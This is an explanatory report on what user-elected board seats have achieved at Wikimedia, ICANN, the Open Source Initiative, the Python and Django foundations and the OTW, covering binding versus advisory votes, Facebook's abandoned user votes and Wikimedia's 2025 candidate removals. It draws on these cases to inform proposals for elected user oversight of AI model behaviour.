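# What user-elected seats on technology governance boards have accomplished

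## What an elected user seat is and where it has been tried

A user-elected seat is a place on a governing board filled by a vote of the people who use or contribute to a technology, either as individuals or through user groups. Wikipedia's editors vote on trustees for the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopaedia, Python programmers elect directors of the foundation behind their language, and fans of fan fiction elect directors for one of its largest archives. Such seats are unusual. Shareholders choose the directors at most technology companies, and existing directors choose the new ones at most nonprofits. These boards are the closest thing to a trial of recent proposals to give users of AI models elected seats overseeing model behaviour, which means how a model responds, refuses and acts, and the written rules its developer trains it to follow.

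### What a seat on a board gives its holder

A governing board has authority over an organisation's staff. The Wikimedia Foundation's handbook for its trustees, as it calls its directors, lists their main decisions: selecting, evaluating and if necessary removing the chief executive, setting that person's pay, deciding long-term strategy, and approving high-level policies. Boards also control money. The Open Source Initiative, a smaller nonprofit, lists approving the budget first among its directors' specific powers on its *Board of Directors* page.

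Directors do not run the organisation from day to day, and Wikimedia tells its trustees to stay out of daily management. A trustee who dislikes a new software feature cannot order an engineer to remove it, but has to persuade a majority of colleagues to change a policy or a budget or, in the extreme case, to replace the chief executive. Wikimedia's trustees are unpaid and should expect to give about 150 hours a year, or roughly three hours a week.

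People often confuse a board seat with other ways organisations hear from users. An advisory council makes recommendations that the board may ignore. Wikimedia's Affiliations Committee, for example, advises the board on which new volunteer groups to recognise. A public consultation collects comments on a proposal but doesn't change who makes the decision. A user vote on a single policy can settle that question, but somebody else has usually written the options, and the voters have no further say after the count. The holder of a board seat votes on everything that comes before the board, for years, and sees confidential papers.

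A board seat may not come with a vote. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has 21 board members, five of whom are non-voting liaisons, according to its *Help Us Shape The Internet's Future*. Elected members who can vote still need a majority to pass a motion. On a twelve-member board that decides by simple majority, six elected members who all agree can block a motion, but they need a seventh vote to pass one.

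The law also limits what voters can expect of the person they elect. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the organisation as a whole rather than for those who elected them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Amended Bylaws Articles IV & V (2020)* cites Florida law for this duty, which includes a duty of care (roughly, to prepare properly and use sound judgement) and a duty of loyalty (to put the organisation's interest ahead of all others, including one's own). Under the same bylaws, new trustees have two weeks to resign any governing or paid post at Wikimedia's affiliates, the independent associations and clubs that support its projects. ICANN's directors must also serve ICANN rather than the groups that selected them.

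Voters cannot instruct an elected director as they could a delegate. A director who goes against most voters, sincerely believing that the organisation needs it, has done nothing legally wrong. The voters' remedy is to choose someone else at the next election, if there is one.

### Who has the legal power to fill the seat

The winner of a binding election takes the seat by law or bylaw without needing the sitting board's consent, whereas after an advisory election the board may accept or refuse the result when it appoints the member. Ballot papers and campaigns can look identical in both.

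The difference depends on who counts as a member of the corporation. A statutory member has legal rights in a nonprofit corporation, usually including the right to elect directors and to sue. A nonprofit without statutory members normally has a self-perpetuating board, whose sitting directors legally choose all new directors. An organization may also use the word "member" for people who lack these rights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) signs up individual members and has invited them to vote, but its *Bylaws* (2006) provides that the corporation "shall have no members" and that a majority of the board elects each new director. OSI's individual members are therefore supporters with a voice in the process rather than statutory members.

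Wikimedia's board is also self-perpetuating. Editors' votes are officially non-binding recommendations, as *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) explains in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. Advisory votes can still carry great weight in practice, and the OSI's board has generally adopted its voters' choices. Their legal status starts to matter when the board and the voters disagree.

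### How a ranked ballot fills several seats

The counting method affects who wins, especially when several seats are open. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank the candidates. Winners' surplus votes and votes for eliminated candidates then pass to voters' next choices.

Suppose five voters are filling two seats from three candidates, Ana, Ben and Chloe. The usual quota for election is the number of ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one. Five divided by three rounds down to one, so the quota is two votes. The ballots are:

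- two voters: Ana, then Ben, then Chloe
- one voter: Ana, then Chloe, then Ben
- one voter: Ben, then Chloe, then Ana
- one voter: Chloe, then Ben, then Ana

Ana has three first choices, one more than the two votes needed for a seat, so she is elected. In one common version of the method, her surplus vote is split equally among her three ballots, so each passes on a third of a vote. Two of these thirds go to Ben, raising him to 1⅔ votes, and one goes to Chloe, raising her to 1⅓. Neither has reached two, so Chloe, in last place, drops out. Her ballots pass to Ben, who now has three votes and takes the second seat.

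STV is attractive because it protects minorities. Any two of these five voters could have elected a candidate by ranking that person first, whatever the other three did. On an ordinary ballot where everyone ticks two names, three voters acting together could have filled both seats.

### The organisations

The Wikimedia Foundation, founded in 2003, hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects and owns their trademarks. In October 2025 its board had twelve members. The community had selected six, the board had appointed five for their expertise, and the twelfth was Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales. The bylaws allow up to sixteen members, with at most eight from the community and affiliates. The board may not appoint another expert if the experts would then outnumber the community and affiliate members.

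ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has tried two different kinds of user seat. In 2000, individual internet users around the world elected five of its directors online. ICANN's *At Large Membership and Elections* (2000) reports over 158,000 applications to take part and over 76,000 activated memberships. ICANN later abolished those seats. Today, one of its sixteen voting directors is selected by At-Large, ICANN's name for its structures representing individual internet users. ICANNWiki's *ICANN Board* lists how the other seats are filled: a nominating committee picks eight directors, bodies representing address registries, country-code domains and generic domains pick two each, and the president has a seat automatically.

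The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the Open Source Definition, the standard for which software licences count as open source. Four of its twelve board seats go to candidates individual members vote for, four to candidates of affiliated organisations, and four to people the board picks itself. The votes for the first eight seats are advisory, and the OSI did not hold its 2026 election.

The Python Software Foundation supports a programming language, and the Django Software Foundation supports a toolkit for building websites in that language. Four seats on the Python board were open in 2026, with voting set for 1 to 15 September, according to the foundation's *PSF Board Election Dates for 2026* (2026). All seven directors on Django's board are elected. The Django foundation's *2026 DSF Board Election Results* lists three new directors with two-year terms and four who won their seats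 a year earlier.

The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) runs Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site, along with a fan wiki, an academic journal and a legal advocacy project. Its members elect a board of seven. In 2026 only three people stood for four open seats, so the election was uncontested, according to the OTW's *Candidates Announcement* (2026).

A platform co-operative is a business that runs an online service and belongs to its members. The members may be customers or the workers who sell through the service, such as drivers or photographers. They elect the board, and each member usually has one vote, however much they have invested.

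| Organisation | Who votes | Seats filled this way | Binding or advisory | First election | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Foundation | Editors, from a list that affiliates may shorten | 6 of 12 | Advisory | 2004 | Board proposed stricter candidate rules in July |
| ICANN, direct election | Individual internet users who registered | 5 of 19 | Binding | 2000 | Abolished |
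| ICANN, At-Large seat | Representatives of user groups | 1 of 16 | Binding | 2010 | New director's term set to start 22 October |
| Open Source Initiative | Individual members (4 seats), affiliated organisations (4 seats) | 8 of 12 | Advisory | 2013 | Paused; review due by September |
| Python Software Foundation | Contributing, Supporting and Fellow members | All | Binding | Early 2000s | Four seats scheduled for a vote in September |
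| Django Software Foundation | Individual Members | 7 of 7 | Binding | By 2024 | Four of the seven terms ending |
| Organization for Transformative Works | Members, who join by donating | 7 of 7 | Binding | By 2009 | Uncontested; fewer candidates than seats |
| Platform co-operatives | Workers, suppliers or customers who are members | Usually all | Binding | Varies | Varies |

At-Large's choice counts as binding because ICANN's sitting board does not approve it. When At-Large picked Justine Chew in February 2026, the name went to the Empowered Community, the body through which ICANN's constituent groups exercise their legal powers, for formal appointment, according to ICANN's *Announcement of the Results of the At-Large Seat 15 Director Selection* (2026). The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has given differing accounts of when its votes began. Its *Announcing the new directors of OSI board*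 (2025) dates them from 2013, while its statement on the 2026 pause refers to fourteen years' experience.

### Users, contributors, donors and member organisations

Few of these voters are "users" in the everyday sense. A user reads the encyclopaedia, visits the website or runs the software. A contributor helps make it by editing, programming or volunteering. A donor helps fund it. A member organisation, such as a national association, takes part in a selection as a body. One person can have several of these roles, but each election gives weight to only some of them.

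Wikipedia reached about two billion devices a month around 2021, by the Wikimedia Foundation's count, but reading it does not qualify anyone to vote. The voters are editors who meet eligibility rules set by the board, and in 2025 the affiliates cut the eligible candidates from twelve to six before the vote. Django's voters are the Individual Members of the Django Software Foundation, who are contributors rather than everyone who builds or visits a Django website. Python's voters are Contributing members, who volunteer time; Supporting members, who pay; and Fellows, who earned the status through past service. At the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), a donation brings the vote, so someone who reads the archive every day but gives nothing cannot vote. The organization's *2025 OTW Election Statistics* (2025) lists 15,138 eligible voters for that year. ICANN's At-Large seat represents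 individuals only through the groups they belong to. Of the elections in the table, ICANN's in 2000 came closest to a vote of ordinary users.

Contributors make a good electorate in some respects, because they know the technology, notice when management gets something wrong, and have a stake in the result. But their interests can differ from those of people who only use the technology. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation discussed a two-week trial that would have let a tenth of readers switch on machine-generated article summaries. Editors objected fiercely. They may well have been right, but the feature was meant for readers, and an editors' vote is weak evidence of what readers wanted. The problem is greater for AI models, because most of their users resemble Wikipedia's readers far more than its editors.

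### Four tests of accomplishment

This report counts an elected member as having accomplished something if the record passes at least one of four tests. Holding a seat or speaking up at meetings does not count by itself.

1. **A decision changed.** The board did something different from what it would otherwise have done. A reversal after an elected member's objection is good evidence, as is a close vote that the elected members tipped. A unanimous vote that included them is very little.
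2. **Information disclosed.** Users or the public learned something that the organisation had been keeping to itself, and an elected member's action was the reason.
3. **An executive held to account.** A chief executive or senior manager faced a consequence, such as dismissal, a resignation under pressure or a forced change of course, and elected members helped to bring it about.
4. **Trust measurably raised.** Users' confidence in the organisation went up after it created the seats, or is higher than at a similar organisation without them, by some measure other than the organisation's own opinion.

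These tests probably undercount quiet influence. If managers drop a plan because they expect an elected director to fight it, the minutes will not show why, and a director bound by confidentiality may be unable to claim credit. The tests can also overstate the seats' effect, because a board that changes course after a public outcry might have done so without elected members. Where the evidence cannot separate the elected member's influence from that of the outcry, it is fair to say only that the member possibly made a difference.

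Trust is the hardest of the four to establish, since organisations seldom survey their users before and after a change in the board. The Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) concludes that the organisation's elections too often "created confusion, operational strain, and diminished trust". That is a serious admission from the body that ran them for more than a decade, but it rests on experience and community feedback, not survey figures.

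## Whether the vote binds the board, and how boards have withdrawn it

The Open Source Initiative could cancel its 2026 election because its directors had never given up the power to fill the seats. Whether a board can do this depends on the rule for who takes a seat after the count, and on who may change that rule. The power to change the rule has turned out to matter at least as much as the result of any one count. ICANN held its binding direct election only once, while Wikimedia's editors have been casting advisory votes since 2004.

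### How a vote becomes a seat

Voters have the strongest legal position when they are statutory members. After they vote, an election officer certifies the result, and the winner becomes a director on the date set in the bylaws. The sitting directors cannot easily cancel the next election. Under California's nonprofit law, which governs both ICANN and the OSI, a board can amend most bylaws on its own, but an amendment that materially harms members' voting rights needs the members' approval.

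An organisation can also hold a binding election among people who are not statutory members, as ICANN did. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) records that the board adopted bylaws in Yokohama on 16 July 2000 that let internet users elect five directors in regional online votes. But the voters had no say over the bylaws, so a sufficient majority of directors could remove the seats just as it had created them.

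ICANN deliberately avoided having statutory members. Under California law, anyone whom a corporation's bylaws entitle to vote for a director is ordinarily a member, with further rights that include suing in the corporation's name under certain conditions. ICANN's bylaws prevent this by stating that it has no members in the legal sense, whatever word its documents use. The people who registered to vote in 2000 were therefore "At Large members" in title only. ICANN's motive was understandable, since tens of thousands of members whose identities it could not check might have brought many lawsuits. But without legal membership, users had no legal means of defending their seats against the rest of the board. ICANN's current structure relies on an exception in the same law for bodies with a right to designate directors. This allows the Empowered Community, which formally appoints the director At-Large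 picks, to appoint and remove directors without being a member.

In an advisory election, staff count the ballots and pass the result to the board, whose directors may look into the winners' backgrounds before voting on whether to appoint them. Until that vote, the winners have no claim to the seats. An organisation's election rules may not make this clear. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Elections of the Board of Directors* page, newly elected directors will take their seats at the next board meeting, which sounds automatic. But the same page allows the board to change the election rules every year, and under the bylaws the board still elects each director.

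The minutes of the Open Source Initiative's *Face to Face Board Meeting* (2025) show how directors used this power in an ordinary year. Three terms were about to end, one of them in an elected seat. The board followed its custom of filling appointed seats as they fall vacant and leaving elected seats empty until the next vote. But it also appointed the outgoing elected director, Catharina Maracke, to one of the vacant appointed seats until September 2026. This let an elected director stay on the board without being re-elected, which was not improper and may have been sensible when the OSI was also losing its executive director.

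### Wikimedia's retreat from membership

Wikimedia's editors came close to being statutory members, and some believed they were. The foundation named the two seats in the first vote, in 2004, Volunteer User Representative and Contributing Active Member Representative because it expected to set up a paying membership, according to The Signpost's *Wikimedia elections* (2005). A year later, the paying membership still did not exist. The Signpost's *Wikimedia Board election* (2005) reported that the bylaws drew distinctions that did not exist in practice, such as the one between paid and unpaid members, and that the board was considering rewriting them.

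The 2006 rewrite of the bylaws removed membership altogether. Some editors objected that the board was abolishing rights they already had. If the bylaws recognised unpaid members, a volunteer could reasonably suppose that editing had made them one, and a board usually has to ask members before taking away their vote. But the foundation had no working membership scheme for anyone to lose, and the facts of 2005 seem to support the board better than the text of the bylaws did. Since the rewrite, every community vote has legally been a recommendation, and the board makes the appointments.

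Two years later the trustees restructured the board, and the new structure lasted more than a decade. According to Resident Mario's *Board of Trustees propose bylaw amendments* (2015), the community filled three of the ten seats, the national chapters two and the board four, and Jimmy Wales held the tenth. The Signpost's *Board restructuring* (2008) describes complaints that so few trustees would face an election. Even the chapters' two seats came with a warning that their holders were not there to represent the chapters' interests.

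By 2015 the board was considering whether votes should determine the seats at all, because the two voting processes drew on similar pools of candidates and the board's own searches had turned up few people from outside the United States and Europe. It was also concerned that chapter members could influence the result twice, once through their chapter and once as individual editors. The trustees suggested, among other ideas, a standing pool of nominees from which the board might select some trustees and the community might elect others. Resident Mario reports that the amendments they proposed that year were milder and mostly concerned term limits.

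The larger change came in December 2020. The bylaws had required "community voting" for the community's seats, but the new text requires only a "Community and/or Affiliate nomination process". The board also dropped the guarantee that community and affiliate trustees would form a majority, not counting Wales's seat, although after much debate it added the narrower limit on appointing experts that applies today. Wales, who thought the board's biggest problem was too little community representation and control, had opposed the draft and promised to support only a version that explicitly named community voting. The final version did not name it, yet Kolbe and colleagues report that the board approved it unanimously, so the trustees chosen by editors and affiliates also voted for it.

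Editors still vote under the new text, but the legal position has changed a good deal. The board could now hand the choice of nominees to a panel without amending the bylaws, and it has already made some use of its discretion, most visibly when it struck two candidates off the 2025 ballot days before voting began. Kolbe and colleagues conclude that "Board elections" is no longer an accurate name. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German affiliate, reached the same conclusion and suggested calling the process a "Board selection process" or a "community consultation".

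### What five or six votes are worth

Elected directors still have to win votes on the board, and the number of seats they hold is a poor guide to how often their votes will matter. The Shapley–Shubik index is a better guide. Suppose directors declare their support for a motion one at a time, in random order. The director who brings the total up to the number needed to pass the motion is pivotal. A director's index is the share of all possible orderings in which he or she is pivotal. Directors who always vote together count as a single voter with all of the group's votes.

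Suppose five elected directors are allied on a board of nineteen, the size of ICANN's in 2002, where a motion needs ten votes. If the other fourteen vote independently, the ordering has fifteen voters, counting the alliance as one. The alliance is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so every number of directors ahead of it, from zero to fourteen, is equally likely.

- With zero to four directors ahead, the alliance brings the total to nine at most, and the motion is still short.
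- With five to nine ahead, the alliance carries the total to ten or more, and is pivotal.
- With ten to fourteen ahead, the motion has already passed.

The alliance is pivotal in five of the fifteen positions, so its index is 1/3. It holds five of the nineteen seats, or about 26% of the board, so its directors have gained a little power by voting together.

Now suppose that the other fourteen also vote as one. They have four votes more than they need, so the five are never pivotal, wherever they come in the order, and their index is zero. The five can speak, ask questions and record their dissent, but they cannot affect the result. A two-thirds requirement would not help them either, because the fourteen would still have more than the thirteen votes required.

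Six seats of twelve, Wikimedia's present arrangement, would give an alliance much more voting power. A motion needs seven votes. If the other six trustees vote independently, the ordering has seven voters, counting the alliance as one. The alliance is pivotal in every position except first, where its six votes leave the motion one short, so its index is 6/7. It still cannot pass a motion alone, and if the other six unite against it, neither side can pass one.

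Going from five user-elected seats in nineteen to six in twelve therefore gives the directors in those seats a veto if they vote together, which matters most when somebody proposes to weaken the seats. But they are not obliged to vote together and may disagree. Wikimedia's 2020 rule change passed with the votes of the trustees one might have expected to resist it.

### ICANN ends direct elections

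Stuart Lynn, about a year into his job as ICANN's president, published his case for reform on 24 February 2002. His main complaint in ICANN's *President's Report* (2002) was that governments, network operators and large businesses were not taking part, and that ICANN was spending its limited time and money on procedure. He considered the argument over elected directors the largest distraction.

Lynn objected to the elections themselves partly on practical grounds. There was no global register of voters and no consistent way to verify identity, so people had good reason to fear fraud and capture. Even an honest election might be decided by issues unrelated to the stability of the domain name system. Three years of discussion, including the work of a committee under a former Swedish prime minister, had produced no plan that the community could agree on. Lynn also objected on principle. He thought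 governments had a better claim to represent the public than "a few thousands of self-selected voters", and he called elections from such a pool "fatally flawed".

The worry about identity was fair, and it applies to any online vote open to all comers. The remark about a few thousand voters was less fair, given that ICANN had counted more than 76,000 activated memberships in 2000. Lynn's alternative also had a representation problem. He proposed a board of fifteen. Governments would nominate five trustees and a nominating committee another five, and all ten would need the board's confirmation. The other five places would go to the chief executive and the chairs of four policy and technical bodies. The nominating committee would consist of three sitting trustees, four people appointed by the board and a non-voting chair chosen by the chief executive. So the board would pick most of the committee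 and then decide whether to accept its nominees. Lynn called the ten nominated trustees "At Large", the name of the elected seats, although users would no longer elect them.

The board considered the question eighteen days later in Accra, Ghana. The draft resolutions endorsed participation by internet users and called for a structure based on local user organisations. They also moved away from global online elections, on the ground that the voters were self-selected, mostly impossible to verify and easy to capture.

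Andy Mueller-Maguhn, whom European users had elected, proposed an amendment requiring a mechanism for electing or selecting successors to the At Large directors. Lynn did not want to dictate the outcome before the wider reform was settled, and another director, Robert Blokzijl, objected to special positions for special-interest groups. Jonathan Cohen thought the terms were very unlikely to run out with no replacements. Karl Auerbach, the director elected from North America, answered that At Large directors had to be on the board while it decided the future of At Large. The board rejected the amendment by twelve votes to five.

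Sang-Hyon Kyong, who did not hold a user-elected seat, then proposed a more modest amendment that would commit the board to extending the terms of the sitting At Large directors if the reform was late. Opponents replied that an extension would require a bylaw change and that the resolutions already provided for avoiding disruption. The amendment lost thirteen to three, with one abstention.

The main resolutions passed by fourteen votes to one, with Auerbach opposed and Mueller-Maguhn and Kyong abstaining. The other three directors whom users had elected in 2000, Ivan Moura Campos, Masanobu Katoh and Nii Quaynor, voted in favour. Campos warned that voting without real participation was at best a smoke screen and at worst dangerous. Katoh thought the first election had been an important start, but that the board could select members by other means and reconsider elections in several years.

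These were defensible positions, but the five user-elected directors did not vote together, as the worked example assumed, on the day their own seats were at stake. Mueller-Maguhn's amendment won the votes of three of them and two other directors. It would have lost even with the votes of Campos and Katoh, which would have given it seven out of seventeen.

The board made its final decision in Bucharest that June. Wagner's *Board Takes Feedback on ICANN Reform* (2002) reports that, according to Lynn, more than 500 people packed the public forum on the eve of the vote. The next day the board adopted the committee's blueprint without amendment. Users got one concession, recorded in ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002), which was that the reform committee would "consider the creation of an At Large Advisory Committee".

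Supporters of the elections were scornful. Jamie Love, a participant in ICANN's discussion lists, wrote that without a vote "you just become a volunteer focus group" for the staff. Lynn replied that the reform committee had already considered most of the critics' points and had not accepted all of them. He added that since ICANN was a private body, "we can structure it any way we want" (Wagner, 2002, *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*). That was a more or less accurate description of users' legal position, since ICANN had no statutory members whose consent the board had to seek.

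ICANN then created the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which still exists. It gave user groups a regular way to comment on policy, but At-Large had no voting director until 2010. Some supporters had left by then. According to *The At-Large*, an organiser's account on CircleID, Lynn's plan was the last straw for some members of the movement, while others stayed on in anger. ICANN had said it wanted broader participation by users, but the reform drove away some who were already participating.

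### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on its terms of service and privacy rules, though only its own policy required it to. It never offered them a board seat, but the votes are relevant to elected seats because they show how a condition attached to a vote can leave the organisation free to ignore the result.

Facebook's user votes began after it changed its terms of service in early 2009. Users formed groups against the change, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy organisation, prepared a federal complaint. Facebook restored the old terms, asked for comments, and let users choose between the old documents and a revised version, according to ABC News' *Facebook's Terms and the Future*. The result would bind the company if at least 30% of users took part. Facebook also adopted a rule that any later proposal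 that drew more than 7,000 comments would go to a site-wide vote, according to Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012).

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 | 0.3% | About 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.038% | About 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.067% | About 300 million |

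The first vote, in 2009, had the highest turnout of the three but reached only a hundredth of the 30% threshold. Most voters preferred the revised documents, and Facebook said it would respect their choice although the result was not binding. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, hoped for greater participation in future and said the company would lower the threshold.

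The turnout requirement was still 30% in December 2012, when Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. The same package would let it combine its own data with data from Instagram, which it had bought. The announcement drew more than 20,000 comments, enough to force a ballot, and users had a week to vote, according to The Daily Dot (2012). Preliminary results in EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) show 589,141 votes for keeping the existing documents and 79,731 for the new ones. This time Facebook disagreed with the voters, but too few people had taken part to bind it, so it could go ahead, as AFP reported in *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012).

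Facebook's stated reason was that the system "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality". The trigger was indeed too low. By late 2012, 7,000 comments amounted to about seven users in every million, so a small campaign could call a vote of a billion people. But Facebook should have raised the trigger. Instead, it kept both the trigger and a turnout threshold that no vote could meet, until it dropped both. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* made the critics' main point, that Facebook had never had a realistic chance of getting 30% of users to vote, let alone within seven days, even when the site was much smaller. EPIC and another advocacy group had meanwhile asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to withdraw the proposal.

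Facebook emailed more than a billion people about the final vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, so secrecy does not explain the low turnout. Most users evidently did not care enough to vote on a pair of legal documents, or thought, correctly, that voting would not make a difference. Either way, the turnout is poor evidence that nonvoters wanted to lose their right to vote. The vote also shows how a turnout condition can make a vote advisory without anyone calling it that. Facebook accepted a non-binding result that it liked and set aside one that it disliked. A similar condition in a proposal for elected seats would leave the appointing company just as free to choose which results to follow.

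### The Open Source Initiative pauses its elections

The OSI's withdrawal is the most recent, and its leaders have been unusually blunt about why. On 17 January 2026 the board accepted an unsolicited proposal to skip the spring election and review how the organisation chooses its directors. In its announcement, the OSI called the elections an experiment that had not worked and described them as "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group".

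According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), voters lost trust because they had reasonably expected its elections to work like any other. The board acted when it did because the OSI was about to hire a permanent executive director, and it did not want that person to inherit a process already in trouble. The announcement mentioned gaming of votes but gave no example, so it is hard to tell whether the OSI meant a particular campaign or a general weakness.

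The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had helped to create the confusion. An earlier version of its *Board Elections* page described "a member-elected Board of Directors" and explained only further down that the results were advisory. A community member who replied to the announcement on the OSI's forum was sympathetic to the staff and saw no major flaw in the previous election that would have changed its outcome, but thought the problem was that the process looked like a conventional election. The commenter suggested telling voters plainly that the board makes the appointments, and having candidates show that they understand a director's duties before they stand, neither of which required the OSI to cancel anything.

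During the disputed 2025 election, *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025) had already called for the OSI to reopen nominations and extend the voting, while accepting that the mistakes were honest.

Readers of LWN, a news site for Linux and free-software developers, were divided in the comments on *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026). One said the OSI had expected to ignore the votes whenever it liked, then retracted the remark as uncharitable. Another asked why the board had waited until the next election was approaching, and objected to the word "experiment" because the Debian project had been holding binding leadership elections for about as long as the OSI had existed. The board's defenders answered that unpaid directors with day jobs deliberate slowly, and that a project leader is different from the board of an American charity. Commenters also offered a counterexample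 in Software in the Public Interest, a nonprofit that supports Debian and other projects and elects its board. A former director recalled that the system "worked fine", although another reader noted that there are rarely more candidates than seats.

These comments come from a small, interested group and cannot show what open-source users in general think. They do weaken the case that elections themselves were at fault. In the OSI's elections, people campaigned and voted as if the outcome were binding, but the board kept the right to decide. Much of the anger came from that mismatch. A board could end it by making the vote binding or by no longer calling it an election. The OSI's review leaned from the start towards keeping the decision with the board, since its instructions were to fit the selection process to the existing bylaws and to study other nonprofits whose boards choose their own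 successors.

While the pause lasts, voters can lose representation without any further decision by the board. If the board keeps to its custom of leaving elected seats empty until the next vote, the voters' share of the board shrinks each time an elected term ends without an election. The board can still fill appointed seats at any meeting.

Duane O'Brien, whose appointment as executive director the Open Source Initiative (OSI) announced in April 2026, took over while the community was still unhappy about the 2025 election, according to FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026). The board's working group ran a public survey on how directors should be "selected and seated" and, according to the OSI's *OSI Governance Survey* (2026) page, was to give the full board recommendations in September. The group published an update on 2 December. In the summary of *Evolving How OSI Is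 Supervised* (2026), the OSI commits its board and leadership to transparent governance "aligned with our bylaws and the needs of the ecosystem". The directors would have to amend those bylaws before any future vote could bind the board.

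## Who is allowed on the ballot

At Wikimedia and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the sitting directors control many of the steps before a candidate's name reaches the ballot. In 2025, Wikimedia's trustees removed two candidates five days before voting opened, and the OSI's board dropped three after voting had closed. Since both votes were advisory, either board could have let the count go ahead and then declined to appoint a winner it thought unsuitable.

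### The steps before a vote

| Step | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Wikimedia candidates must be adults, speak fluent English and not have worked recently for the foundation | The board |
| Nomination | The OSI's affiliated organisations nominate people for their seats, and individual members nominate themselves | The nominators, within deadlines the OSI sets |
| Nominating committee | ICANN's committee picks eight directors, with no vote by users | The committee's members |
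| Shortlisting | Wikimedia's affiliates cut the list when too many people apply | The affiliates |
| Background check and interview | Wikimedia's Governance Committee examines candidates' records and questions them | A committee of sitting trustees |
| Agreement signed in advance | In 2025 the OSI counted votes only for candidates who had signed its board agreement | The board |

Eligibility rules cause the least trouble when anyone can check them. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation asked candidates for proof of identity and age, a real name on the application and, from those qualifying as editors, a first edit before 17 June 2024. It also excluded anyone under a ban or block of 30 days or more on more than one project. Its election FAQ (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025) explains that trustees need English because the board works in English and cannot have confidential papers translated. This excludes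 many editors of Wikipedias in other languages, but they know about the requirement before they apply. Interviews are harder to prepare for or challenge because the interviewers also decide what counts as a good answer.

### Wikimedia removes two candidates

The 2025 selection was meant to replace two outgoing trustees. Seventeen people applied, the foundation found twelve eligible, and the affiliates shortlisted six. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025) reproduces the original timetable, which put the background checks in October and November, after the vote.

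On 10 August The Jerusalem Post published an article about one of the six, Ravan al-Taie, an Iraqi editor who sat on several Wikimedia committees. Its headline said that she had denied that rape was used in the attacks of 7 October 2023 and had posted a Hamas symbol. The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, called the headline slightly misleading because the denial was in a post she had shared from someone else, but described other posts of hers as inflammatory. Two more outlets covered the story in the following weeks.

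Eleven days after the article, the board's Governance Committee and the volunteer Elections Committee announced that the background checks, media checks and interviews would take place before the vote. They moved the start of voting from 27 August to 8 October. According to Kolbe and colleagues, the accompanying FAQ cited the organisation's greater visibility and possible risks to individuals. It also ruled out replacing a disqualified finalist with one of the six people the affiliates had passed over, so any disqualification would shorten the ballot.

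The board adopted a written Candidate Review Process on 1 October. The policy had the Governance Committee decide who was suitable for the board to consider. It required the foundation's lawyers to look for breaches of the codes of conduct, conflicts of interest, and anything suggesting a reputational, financial or operational risk. On 3 October the board's chair, Nataliia Tymkiv, announced that the trustees had unanimously approved four candidates. She did not name the other two, al-Taie and Lane Rasberry.

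In her statement for the Wikimedia Foundation (2025), Tymkiv gave general reasons. The board wanted to treat community candidates and its own appointees alike, and to ensure that everyone on the ballot could take a seat if elected. The interviews assessed judgement, discernment and discretion, and she acknowledged that these were partly subjective. She also wrote that the foundation needed a "strongly unified board" in difficult times. The phrase was unfortunate when the board was removing candidates, and several editors took it as a sign that the trustees did not want dissenters.

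In a reply the same day, Rasberry said the board had cited a lack of experience in collective decision-making on the wikis, offered training, and suggested standing again in two years. Rasberry had asked the foundation for its reasons and agreed to their publication, on the ground that silence would do more harm than anything the board might reveal. The official call for candidates, which The Signpost (2025) printed in June, stated that candidates should have served on a decision-making body, so the criterion existed before October. But the foundation had already found Rasberry eligible, and the affiliates had then picked Rasberry for the shortlist. Samuel Klein, a veteran of the movement, objected that more than fifteen years and 60,000 edits involve a great deal of community governance. That is true of Wikipedia, but this experience differs from serving on a board with a budget.

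On 9 October a trustee, Victoria Doronina, gave her own reasons for not supporting either candidate. Another trustee, Lorenzo Losa, quickly clarified that she was not writing in an official capacity. Doronina thought some of al-Taie's social media posts put the foundation's reputation at risk. She objected to Rasberry over a plan for a "Right to Information" project, in which editors would organise to send information requests to Rasberry as a trustee. She took this to mean that Rasberry intended to disclose confidential material. A trustee who leaked board papers would breach a duty, but one who collected requests and argued inside the board for releasing more would not. Voters could have judged which of these Rasberry had in mind.

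Al-Taie published a defence on 11 October that several contributors had helped write. In it she argued that the newspaper had distorted her words through poor translation, that she had suffered online harassment as a result, and that some trustees might have relied on the article. Three days later she filed a conduct complaint against Doronina, alleging defamation and a breach of confidentiality. By 19 October, four members of the responsible committee had voted to decline the case and none had voted to accept it.

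The Wikipedian found al-Taie's defence unconvincing and the board's concern about her judgement reasonable, but blamed the trustees for not explaining themselves. It found Rasberry's removal more puzzling, and repeated a rumour that the board had wanted to avoid singling al-Taie out. No public evidence supports the rumour, which spread partly because the board had published no specific reason for either decision.

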